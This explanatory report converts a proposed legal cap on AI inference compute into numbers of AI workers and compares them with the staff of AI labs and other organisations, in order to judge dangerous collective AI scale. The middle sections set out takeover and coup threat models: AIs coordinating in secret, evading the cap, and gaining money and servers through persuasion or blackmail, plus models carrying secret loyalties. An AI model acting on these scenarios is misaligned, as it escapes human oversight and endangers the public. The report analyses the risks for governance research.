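# Human organisation sizes as benchmarks for dangerous collective AI scale

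## Inference caps and the number of AI workers they permit

In AI governance, the staff numbers of human organisations serve as a benchmark for how many AI workers acting together could be dangerous. A company can run as many copies of a trained AI model as its computers allow, so the size of its AI workforce depends on hardware rather than hiring. Some researchers therefore want governments to limit how much computation an AI system may perform each second. Such a limit can run to twenty zeros, so it is easier to judge when converted into a number of workers and compared with an organisation whose abilities are familiar, such as a military hacking unit or the wartime project that built the atomic bomb.

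Converting an inference cap into a number of AI workers starts with how an AI model runs. A modern model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer combines with the user's input by multiplying and adding. Developers set the weights during training. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference. Engineers measure the computation for both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic operations, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A language model writes in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of a word, and each token takes roughly two FLOP for every weight used.

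An AI agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a multi-step task with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Each step requires inference, the computation that produces the model's outputs. An inference cap is a legal limit on the FLOP/s that an AI system may use for inference, so it limits how many agents can work at once at a given speed.

### Aguirre's proposal

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) calls for hard limits on the computation used to train a neural network and on the speed at which it runs. Its author, Anthony Aguirre, is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The essay's 2025 version, *Keep the Future Human*, proposes figures for both limits in its chapter "How to not build AGI". Countries that host AI systems would set a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP on all the computation behind an output,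 including training, and 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes its outputs. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s to a regulator. The 10^18 FLOP/s threshold corresponds to about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of the newer B200s, which together cost some $5 million at the time.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sketch how enforcement might work. Chip makers would build in a lock controlled by a remote "governor", and any cluster of closely linked chips able to perform 10^18 FLOP/s would need the governor's regular permission to keep computing. The United States would start the scheme alone. Later, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee it, and could lower the limits as algorithms improve or raise them if developers proved their systems safe. Systems above 10^20 FLOP/s would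 be illegal until the signatory states agreed to lift the cap.

Aguirre wants the cap mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the combined expertise of humanity. He chose computation because regulators can measure it and because it depends on scarce hardware. Software can easily be copied across borders, but only ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of those chips. He concedes that the cap is a blunt tool, because computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He thinks the cap is unlikely to stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low, and he expects it to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper.

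None of these reasons involves a number of workers. The 10^20 figure is a starting value, "adjustable as appropriate", and anyone who wants a head count has to derive it.

### One connected system or one operator

The chapter applies the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s to "an AI system (of connected neural networks and other software)" rather than to everything a company runs, so the cap does not fix the size of a company's entire AI workforce. The appendixes define "connected" with what Aguirre calls a compute causal graph. An output's graph contains every digital computation whose result could have changed the output if it had been different. The inference rate is the computation that enters the graph between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. Training does not affect the rate, because it is already in the graph when the first output appears.

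Suppose a thousand agents post notes to a shared message board and read one another's notes. A different note from any agent could change what the others write next, so the computation of all thousand counts towards a single rate. Two fleets of agents that work on unrelated jobs and exchange nothing have separate graphs, and each may run at the full 10^20 FLOP/s. Under the definition, computations count as linked unless there is a clear reason to think them independent. However, the graph also stops wherever a human has made a significant change to the input. A company could therefore run several capped fleets side by side, with human managers who read one fleet's results and write new instructions for another, and each fleet would still be a separate system if the definition is read strictly.

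Keep the Future Human is not entirely consistent about what the cap covers. A table of risk tiers in its appendixes applies the same 10^20 FLOP/s to "any model", which could mean all the running copies of a model, even if their jobs are unrelated. A chat service with millions of separate customers might exceed the cap under that wording but stay far below it under the causal definition. The causal definition is more carefully worded and matches the chapter, so it seems fair to read any worker count at the cap as applying to one connected system.

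Neither the chapter nor the appendixes limit how many such systems one operator may have, and the world's AI computing power is enough for some 200 to 400 of them at the cap. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At that rated speed, the cap equals about 50,000 H100s, or about 100,000 in the more precise 16-bit arithmetic that Aguirre uses, which halves the chip's speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts global AI computing power at around 20 million H100 equivalents.

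### Counting by brains

Brain-based conversion divides the available FLOP/s by an estimate of the human brain's computation, usually 10^15 FLOP/s. Joseph Carlsmith arrived at this figure in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, where he judged it more likely than not that so much computation would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. At that rate the cap permits

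10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000

brains that run without pause. A full-time employee works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so 100,000 brains that never rest could fill 100,000 × 168/40 = 420,000 forty-hour posts.

Estimates of the brain's computation vary. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI would need, which would raise the number of workers to a million. A reader replied that the essay overlooks how conventional chips run neural circuits. Aguirre's range for matching the speed of human text processing, which he based on a language model rather than neuroscience, is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, or 10,000 to 100,000 workers at the cap. The original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly needed 560 trillion FLOP per token, and keeping up with human thought takes about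 seven tokens a second, which gives roughly 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. He adds that Llama 405B, a later model of comparable quality, may need as little as a tenth of that.

The Llama figure points to a weakness of counting by brains. A brain-based count stays at 100,000 however efficient the model in use is, because it assumes a hypothetical program exactly as efficient as a brain. It indicates what might be possible, but is a poor guide to what a particular model can currently do.

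The inference cap limits only the product of the number of AI workers and their speed. A budget that runs 100,000 brain-equivalents at human speed could instead run 1,000 at a hundred times human speed. Aguirre asks whether a chief executive could keep up with a company in which everyone else works that fast.

### Counting by tokens

Token-based conversion starts from existing models and divides the tokens a system can produce in a day by the tokens needed for one human workday. The result is a number of worker-equivalents, where one worker-equivalent is the amount of AI activity that does as much of a given task as one full-time human worker. In October 2025, Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* and called the result a speculative back-of-the-envelope estimate.

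Epoch AI first estimated OpenAI's daily output of tokens. It inferred from press reports that the company had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used about 480,000 of them for inference. Chips seldom reach their rated speed when they serve a language model, so Epoch assumed they ran at 5% to 30% of that speed, which yields around 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably had between 50 billion and 300 billion active weights and so needed 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token. Dividing the daily FLOP by the FLOP per token gives 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

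Epoch AI then checked this estimate against usage. ChatGPT users were probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, plus another 25% for developers using OpenAI's API, that makes about 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gives a median of 19 trillion. Google's models were reportedly processing about 35 trillion a day, so the figure is at least plausible.

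The number of tokens in a person's working day is harder to estimate, because nobody can count the tokens in human thought. One method uses the speed of thought, which Epoch AI takes to be around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing OpenAI's daily output of 19 trillion tokens by that figure gives 80 million workers. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought, which may well be false. Another method uses the number of tokens the model needs for work that people have also done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has timed human experts on software tasks and given the same tasks to AI. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. By this measure, OpenAI's daily output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.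 Combining the two methods, Epoch AI arrived at a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

It takes little to get from OpenAI to the cap. Spread over a day, 10^25 FLOP is about 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so the cap is close to the whole of OpenAI's inference in the autumn of 2025. Over the 86,400 seconds of a day, the cap allows 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP, and

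7 million × (8.64 × 10^24 / 10^25) ≈ 6 million

workers, or about 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s for each. The 90% interval scales in the same way, to roughly 350,000 to 260 million.

At the cap, the token-based estimate of six million workers is 60 times the brain-based estimate of 100,000. Epoch AI compared the methods for OpenAI and described the brain-based figure as around 500 times smaller than its own, but the figures it gives, 100,000 and 7 million, differ by a factor of 70. These ratios overstate the disagreement because the token-based workers count as working eight hours a day, while the brains run continuously. In a day, 100,000 brains complete the equivalent of 300,000 eight-hour shifts, which reduces the difference at the cap to a factor of about 20.

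How regulators count FLOP matters nearly as much. The figure of 6 million workers assumes that the cap limits the arithmetic a system actually performs, which is how the causal definition reads. But Keep the Future Human's appendixes also give the cluster's total speed as an approximation, and their hardware rules are based on what a cluster can do. If regulators used rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the cap would cover about a tenth of the chips that OpenAI was using for inference, and the permitted workforce would fall to about 740,000. If they used rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the permitted workforce would be twice as large.

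*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent and higher estimate of how many top human researchers a single developer's computers could replace if AI reached expert level in AI research. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day. They equate a researcher's workday with 500,000 tokens, the average that models produced in a test where they worked for up to eight hours on AI research problems. Dividing capacity by tokens per workday gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

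Chan and colleagues' range does not independently support the 2025 figure, because they follow the same method. They also assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models. Their range applies to one large developer and falls entirely within Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI, but it does not convert cleanly to the cap because they start from tokens and give no FLOP total.

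### What the unit leaves out

A worker-equivalent exists only for tasks that the AI can do. Epoch AI said that 7 million digital workers could not have replaced 7 million employees, because people could still do many things that GPT-5 could not do with any amount of inference. The organisation's economic model, described in *GATE* (2025), has one variable for the number of digital workers available for automated tasks and another for the share of tasks that can be automated. A cap on FLOP/s directly limits the number of workers, while the share of tasks depends heavily on how capable the AI is.

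That share has grown quickly since the 2025 estimate. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, according to which AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced staff could finish in hours or days, so it counts as zero workers on those tasks whatever the inference cap.

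Even among tasks the AI can do, the compute needed to match one human worker varies enormously. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would amount to. At the other extreme, Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each ARC-AGI question. Each is an abstract visual puzzle that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds. With that much compute per question, matching one person's pace takes about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the entire cap.

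| Basis of the count | FLOP/s per worker | Workers at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles (Aguirre) | 10^20 | 1 |
| GPT-4 at the speed of human thought (Aguirre) | 3 × 10^15 | about 33,000 |
| Human brain, running without pause | 10^15 | 100,000 |
| Human brain, in forty-hour posts | 2.4 × 10^14 | 420,000 |
| GPT-5, thinking speed and software tasks combined (Epoch AI) | 1.7 × 10^13 | 6 million |

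The rows for named models also go out of date. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* pages report that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Some of this decline comes from cheaper chips, which don't change how many workers a cap on FLOP/s permits. But Chan and colleagues attribute a substantial fraction of such price declines to better software, which lets the same FLOP/s support more workers. A fixed cap therefore permits a larger workforce each year for any job that AI can already do, though the newest and hardest jobs may at first need as much compute as the puzzles did for o3.

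The number of agents a system can run depends on memory as well as FLOP/s. An agent with a long task has to keep a lot of text in memory, and the chip then spends much of its time fetching data instead of calculating. Epoch AI therefore based a count it published in October 2026 on the supply of memory. It found that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. In November it introduced an index of inference capacity that adds memory and communication between chips to FLOP/s, according to its *Our latest work* page. So two systems at the same cap could run quite different numbers of agents, depending on their hardware. These figures are for running agents, each of which may do more or less in a day than a human worker.

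Some forecasters think the unit misleads more than it helps, mostly because people repeat the headline number without the condition that it covers only tasks the AI can do. They also suspect that work requiring a lot of judgement and background knowledge, such as leading a team or founding a company, would take far more tokens per day than the routine programming and analysis on which the estimates are based. If so, 6 million is too high for AIs doing senior work, even if it is about right for AIs doing junior programming.

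## Arguments from the size of a workforce to its danger

A count of AI workers indicates danger only if something connects the number to what the workers could do. Comparisons with human organisations supply that connection through an argument that people usually leave implicit:

1. An organisation of N people achieved or threatened some outcome X, such as building an atomic bomb or breaking into a rival state's computer networks.
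2. The organisation's power to do X came from its workers' skilled labour.
3. N AI workers could supply that labour.
4. Therefore, N AI workers could achieve X.

Personnel records, budgets and leaked documents can test premise 1 because they show how large N was. Testing premise 2 requires records that separate core specialists, who do an organisation's skilled mental work, from its builders, plant operators and guards. Evidence about AI itself can test premise 3. This evidence comes from records of agents working in large numbers, and from experiments and economic models on whether extra workers add output.

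Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only what AI workers could do, not what they or their operators would choose to do. It also leaves out how long the work would take. A thousand people working for three years put in 3,000 worker-years, and a thousand AI workers at human speed would also need about three years. The organisations chosen as yardsticks are mostly famous because they succeeded, while others of the same size failed. A workforce of N was enough at least once, under favourable conditions, but a smaller one might have been enough too. A regulator's cap just below N would therefore be safe only if N was the minimum.

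### Published versions

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. He regards firms, academic communities and countries as collective intelligences already, and thinks such groups do best on problems that they can split into parts and solve in parallel. His threshold is far above any single organisation, so an AI workforce that only matched a state hacking unit would not be a collective superintelligence, though it could still do a lot of harm.

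Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 on his blog Cold Takes that AI could threaten civilisation without being superintelligent. In the post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he writes that earlier arguments relied on what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, such as hacking, persuasion and strategy far beyond human ability. Karnofsky assumes only an AI that can do roughly what a person can do from a computer. Training such a system would take far more computation than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computation needed to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies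 could then earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Google and the armed forces serve only to convey scale here. Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs that come to rival the whole of humanity in numbers and resources, which makes it hard to apply to one capped system. The 6 million workers estimated for a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s are about 0.1% of the world's working-age population. But the cap applies to each system separately. If the world's 20 million or so H100 equivalents all ran as OpenAI's 480,000 inference chips did in 2025, they would supply

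7 million × (20 million / 480,000) ≈ 290 million

workers, which is close to Karnofsky's number. AIs that secretly coordinated across companies would count as a single system under Aguirre's causal definition and so would break the cap, but a regulator would have to notice the coordination first.

The phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It describes millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) gives the country a population of 50 million and asks what a national security adviser should think if it appeared in about 2027 and could take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He argues that it would have a fairly good chance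 of taking over the world if it chose to. Governments have worried about human countries such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union doing this, he reasons, so it should also be possible for a more capable country made of AI.

This is close to the numbered argument, except that Amodei assumes premise 3 by defining his geniuses as able to do any mental work that ordinary staff can do. His country is also far larger than the cap would permit. Fifty million workers at ten times human speed do as much as 500 million at normal speed, about 80 times the 6 million estimated for the cap, even assuming that a genius needs no more computation than GPT-5 did.

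Chan and colleagues apply the argument to AI research, where X is a radical acceleration of AI progress. They compare the millions of expert-level automated researchers that one developer's computers could run with the thousands of people who work at frontier AI labs. They suggest this difference could matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. They also expect that, once research is fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Because this growth comes from software, a cap on FLOP/s would not stop it.

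A ratio of a thousand to one leaves a lot of room for error. If 99% of the work of 2 million AI researchers were wasted, the rest would still equal the work of 20,000 people. But extra workers don't help when the job has to wait for something other than labour. Chan and colleagues list several such frictions, including the computation needed for experiments.

All three of these arguments about AI rely on an AI workforce that is much larger than a human organisation, much more capable, or both. A low enough cap on the number of AI workers would remove most of the advantage in numbers, which would make the objections below stronger.

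### Large groups of capable people already exist

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre concedes that AI at the level of human experts could perhaps be managed, even if it acted autonomously, because the world already has lots of very smart people with goals of their own and they are "more-or-less manageable". He is talking about people in general, but the point extends to organisations. The largest companies employ far more people than any hacking unit, and governments do not treat the size of their workforces as a security threat.

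Aguirre replies that AI would not stay at human level. Developers compete to build stronger systems, users who fall behind feel forced to adopt them, and AI that is as good as its developers at AI research could improve itself. He compares a person in command of a superintelligence to a fern in control of General Motors. In support, he cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. Roughly, a controller needs at least as many ways to act as the controlled system has ways to vary. This reply abandons the argument from headcount, because the danger now comes from the AI's quality and speed, for which no human organisation is a useful benchmark.

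A better defence of headcount is that people are manageable largely because they do not all work towards the same end. Eight billion people belong to rival states, firms and parties, and those who try to do serious harm usually meet resistance from others. Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs coordinate. A fleet of agents under common direction resembles an army more than a population, so the right comparison with an organisation's staff is the number of agents pursuing a shared aim. Large human groups of that kind have not always been manageable, as Amodei's two examples show.

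Some people expect a balance of power to keep AI workforces in check, as it often does with armies. If many companies and governments had their own AI, no single workforce could overpower the rest. Karnofsky thinks this fails if the AIs share goals against humans, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs compared with people. Amodei considers the case where humans remain in charge of their AIs, and argues that only comparably powerful AI could defend against a country of geniuses. He fears that the leader could use its AI to design the next generation and pull further ahead. A cap that bound every country would limit such a lead in computation, but not in software.

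### Law, money, territory and physical access

Premise 2 attributes an organisation's power to skilled labour, but much of that power may come from things a headcount doesn't measure. The staff of a state hacking unit have a government that pays them and protects them from prosecution at home, and a nuclear weapons programme needs land and industrial plants as well as physicists. Amodei makes a similar point about AI companies, which have data centres, expertise and millions of users but lack the "legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". He says much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would therefore be illegal or at least very suspicious. Chan and colleagues also accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

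The usual reply is that enough skilled labour can obtain the rest. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could make money by trading or research, and get people to rent servers and property for them by persuasion, payment or blackmail. They could then build a base that governments would hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the Internet, and thinks we should worry about such people even though they could never set foot on Earth. He concedes that the ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe to run.

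On physical access, Amodei answers that AI could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up the development of robots. He adds that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

These replies are plausible but only sketched, and Karnofsky calls his own necessarily speculative. His reply also assumes hundreds of millions of AI copies. It is much less clear that a few thousand AI workers could acquire a state's resources from nothing before anybody stopped them.

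The objection is much weaker if a government runs the AI workers, because the government already has the legal authority, budget and laboratories, and the AI adds labour to them. Its strength also depends on the kind of harm. Hacking requires little beyond computers, a network connection and skill, so headcount should be a fairly good guide to what a fleet of agents could hack. It is a poor guide for nuclear weapons, which also require plants to produce the nuclear material.

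The size of a workforce can matter little against nuclear weapons, since a state that has them can deter a country with far more skilled workers. Amodei is not sure that this deterrence would work against 50 million geniuses. They might find ways to track nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. Or they might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, without there ever being a clear moment to retaliate. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on deterrence.

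### Workers who never refuse

Headcount can also understate the danger. An organisation of N people can do X only if enough of them cooperate, and human staff sometimes refuse orders, leak, strike or resign. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe this reluctance as a crucial check on power throughout history. One of their examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. They also point out that whistleblowers make it harder for companies to get away with wrongdoing, that soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, and that even autocrats need the support of groups such as the army. The check is far from perfect, since the next official in line in 1973 did dismiss the prosecutor.

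Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this check in three ways. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to that one person. Someone who controlled AI development could give systems a secret loyalty, which they would pass on to the systems they helped build, until armies or governments deployed systems that had it. Or a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle, or hack into military robots. The plotters might not need a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other forces from intervening. Strikes and civil disobedience would also be less effective afterwards, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. Amodei makes the same point about dictatorships, whose cruelty has so far been limited by what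 the people who carry out their orders are willing to do.

How much the obedience of AI workers changes the comparison depends on the outcome. A wartime weapons project whose staff believe in the war loses little to refusal, so N obedient AI workers would have no great advantage over N people. For a coup or an illegal attack, the advantage could be decisive. There may also be outcomes that no human organisation of any size has achieved because too many of its members would have objected, and for these there is no historical N on which to base a cap.

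Identical copies make the difference larger. Suppose that each of 1,000 employees independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a plan. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

If 1,000 copies of a model had exactly the same disposition and either all leaked or all kept quiet, the chance of a leak would be only 0.1%. Real copies see different parts of a job and do not always respond in the same way, so the true chance would lie between 0.1% and the figure for copies that act independently. This correlation could also benefit the public, since every copy of a model that reliably refused to help with a coup would refuse.

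AI workers need not be obedient, and chatbots already refuse some requests. Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. They want developers to write rules against helping with coups and to audit models for secret loyalties, and governments to buy military AI from several suppliers. But they doubt that such rules would settle every case. During a constitutional crisis it may be unclear which orders are lawful, and an AI would be easier to fool than a human official if it knew less about the situation. Their argument also concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence. Two of the three routes also require institutions such as governments and armies to have put that AI in important positions.

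### Speed, copying and recruitment

Under a cap, running AI workers faster means running fewer of them, but they finish their work sooner. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops can do 30 days of human thinking in one day, and that one a hundred times as fast can do 300. If a project took 1,000 people three years, 1,000 AI workers at ten times human speed could do the same amount of work in under four months, or in about a month if they also worked around the clock. This assumes that they never have to wait for an experiment or a delivery. The shorter schedule would leave less time for anyone trying to detect or stop them.

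Copying changes the quality of the workforce as well as its size. Davidson and colleagues cite research that found a 25-fold difference in productivity between a median worker and one three standard deviations above the average. A human organisation can hire only a few such people, while an AI company could in principle fill every post with its best performer. It could also afford to spend enormous sums training one system, because every copy inherits the result. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, while Davidson and colleagues estimate that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion in 30 years. But copies also inherit the original's flaws, including any secret loyalty.

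Human organisations also have to find their staff. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. A state that wanted a million more would need many years to educate them. Davidson and colleagues calculate that by 2030 the largest AI company could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers, if AI matched the brain's efficiency. They assume that this company has a thousand times the computation that Aguirre's cap allows one system.

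A workforce of AI agents could also change jobs almost at once. If the model had the skills, a company could have all its agents answering customers and writing software one day and looking for weaknesses in other countries' networks the next. Rival states can sometimes see a human hacking unit grow as it recruits, trains and moves into new buildings, but they might get no such warning of this switch. Comparisons with a hacking unit or a weapons project should therefore use the number of capable agents the computers could run, regardless of what the agents are doing now.

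## Company records: the staff of AI labs and of the largest firms

Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, should be the most important benchmark for anyone designing an inference cap. Their staff have shown what a workforce of that size and skill can build, and they work almost entirely at computers, as AI agents would. An AI workforce that matched a lab's researchers and had enough computing power for experiments could presumably build frontier models too, including its own successors.

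### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the firmest count, because it filed in 2026 to sell shares to the US public and had to describe its workforce to investors. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the filing. The company's pay bill seems to confirm this. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives an average cost of $106,920 per employee per month, and

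$1.7 billion / (3 × $106,920) ≈ 5,300.

But Kabir probably got the average by dividing the bill by the reported headcount, in which case the match is not independent evidence.

OpenAI's numbers come from journalists. In March 2026, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the company planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of the year. The Information, a technology news site, still gave roughly 4,500 on an organisation chart dated 16 July. Steady hiring would have brought OpenAI to nearly 6,000 by then, so either hiring was slow or the chart's figure was out of date. The number in late 2026 could be anywhere from 4,500 to 8,000.

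Google DeepMind had about 5,600 employees in March 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier, according to The Information's *Google DeepMind* (2025). *Google DeepMind* (Woo, 2025), an update from that September, repeats the figure, so it is best dated to March. Some of the growth came from reorganisation. Woo reported in *Google DeepMind's Expanding Org* that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, took over the teams behind the Gemini chatbot and Google's AI Studio, which makes software for app developers, along with research groups from elsewhere in Google. DeepMind has probably grown since. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) cited data from the firm Zeki showing that DeepMind was hiring about two research and advanced-engineering staff for every one who left, down from twelve in 2023.

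### Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs

Figures for the other labs are older and rougher. Meta's AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had just under 3,000 people after cutting about 600 posts in October 2025, according to press reports at the time. xAI reportedly had about 1,500 data annotators, who label and grade examples for training, before dismissing about 500 of them in September 2025. SpaceX has since bought xAI, which makes a separate headcount harder to get.

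The Chinese labs are much smaller. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model lists about 200 contributors. Roughly 150 of them worked in research and engineering, and the rest in data annotation, business and compliance. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had a few hundred staff in 2025.

| Lab | Staff | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 5,600 | March 2025 | The Information |
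| Anthropic | about 5,300 | September 2026 | registration filing, via EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | about 4,500 | March 2026 | Fortune |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | just under 3,000 | October 2025 | press reports |
| Moonshot | a few hundred | 2025 | press reports |
| DeepSeek | about 200 | December 2024 | contributors to V3 |

In October 2025, Epoch AI guessed in a footnote that all the frontier labs together had on the order of 10,000 employees. Company records fit this guess. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2025), a page of estimates from a sales-software company, put OpenAI at 2,659 people that July. Adding DeepMind's 5,600 and the 940 that Anthropic had at the end of 2024 gives about 9,200.

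The latest counts for the same three labs add up to 15,400, or two-thirds more. Anthropic accounts for about 4,400 of the extra 6,200 people and OpenAI for the rest. DeepMind adds nothing to the increase because both sums use its figure from March 2025. With Meta and the smaller labs, the total is probably close to 20,000, and it would be higher if OpenAI met its hiring target. Epoch AI wanted to show that 7 million digital workers would far outnumber the people who do AI research. Doubling the human total hardly affects that point, since it reduces the ratio from 700 to one to 350 to one.

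### Researchers and other staff

To judge whether AI could improve AI, the relevant staff to count are researchers and engineers, but labs rarely publish their number. Unify's rough breakdown of OpenAI's staff in 2025 puts 233 people in business management, 225 in marketing and product, 212 in human resources, 128 in finance and administration, 107 in sales and support, and 274 in operations, IT, legal and other work. That leaves about 1,480 of the 2,659, or 56%, in engineering and research.

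These data are poor. A summary on one of Unify's pages lists 5,012 OpenAI employees in New York, nearly twice the total staff given on the same page, while the more detailed breakdown lists 244 there. If the 56% share is roughly right and still held in 2026, OpenAI would have about 2,500 engineers and researchers, and Anthropic, if it resembles OpenAI, would have about 3,000. Many of the engineers work on apps, billing and customer tools, so fewer people work on improving the models. Fortune's August article describes the researchers and engineers with the experience to train and improve frontier models as a relatively small group.

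Even the word "researcher" covers a lot. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how AI agents have changed the company's research, it means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the others. The report uses a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases:

1. Decide what to work on and where to put resources.
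2. Design the research ideas and the engineering.
3. Build the code and datasets.
4. Run training and tests, and keep the hardware working.
5. Analyse the results.
6. Communicate findings and decisions.

An AI workforce would have to cover all six phases to replace a lab's core specialists. OpenAI warns that a failure at any point in the research process can delay everything else, and its staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A thousand agents that can only write code therefore do not match a thousand-person research department, though they could make a smaller human department much more productive.

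### How few people it takes to build a frontier model

Current headcounts exaggerate the number of people needed to build a frontier model, because the labs hired most of their staff after they had reached the frontier. In *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Pasricha reported in late 2023 that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees that February to 770. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a company of about 400 people, including lawyers and recruiters, was enough to build the leading model at the time. Anthropic started the same year with 85 people and released its first Claude model in March. According to Contrary Research, Dario and Daniela Amodei, both vice presidents at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in 2021 with several OpenAI colleagues.

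Several separate AI labs reached or approached the frontier with a few hundred people each. Together they are better evidence than a single famous project would be, because it is unlikely that any one of them was just lucky. They also lower the estimate of the minimum staff needed to reach the frontier. A regulator who wanted to keep an AI workforce smaller than a lab would have to cap it at the equivalent of a few hundred skilled researchers, since a limit of 5,000 workers would be far too loose.

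The early staff numbers may be too low as a guide to the present. GPT-4's developers built on a decade of published research and relied on Microsoft for their computers, and DeepSeek could study what its American rivals had already done. Today's models are also harder to beat than those of 2022, but the growth in staff since then is a poor measure of how much harder, because much of it served a growing business. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, and sales on that scale require salespeople, support staff and engineers to keep the service running.

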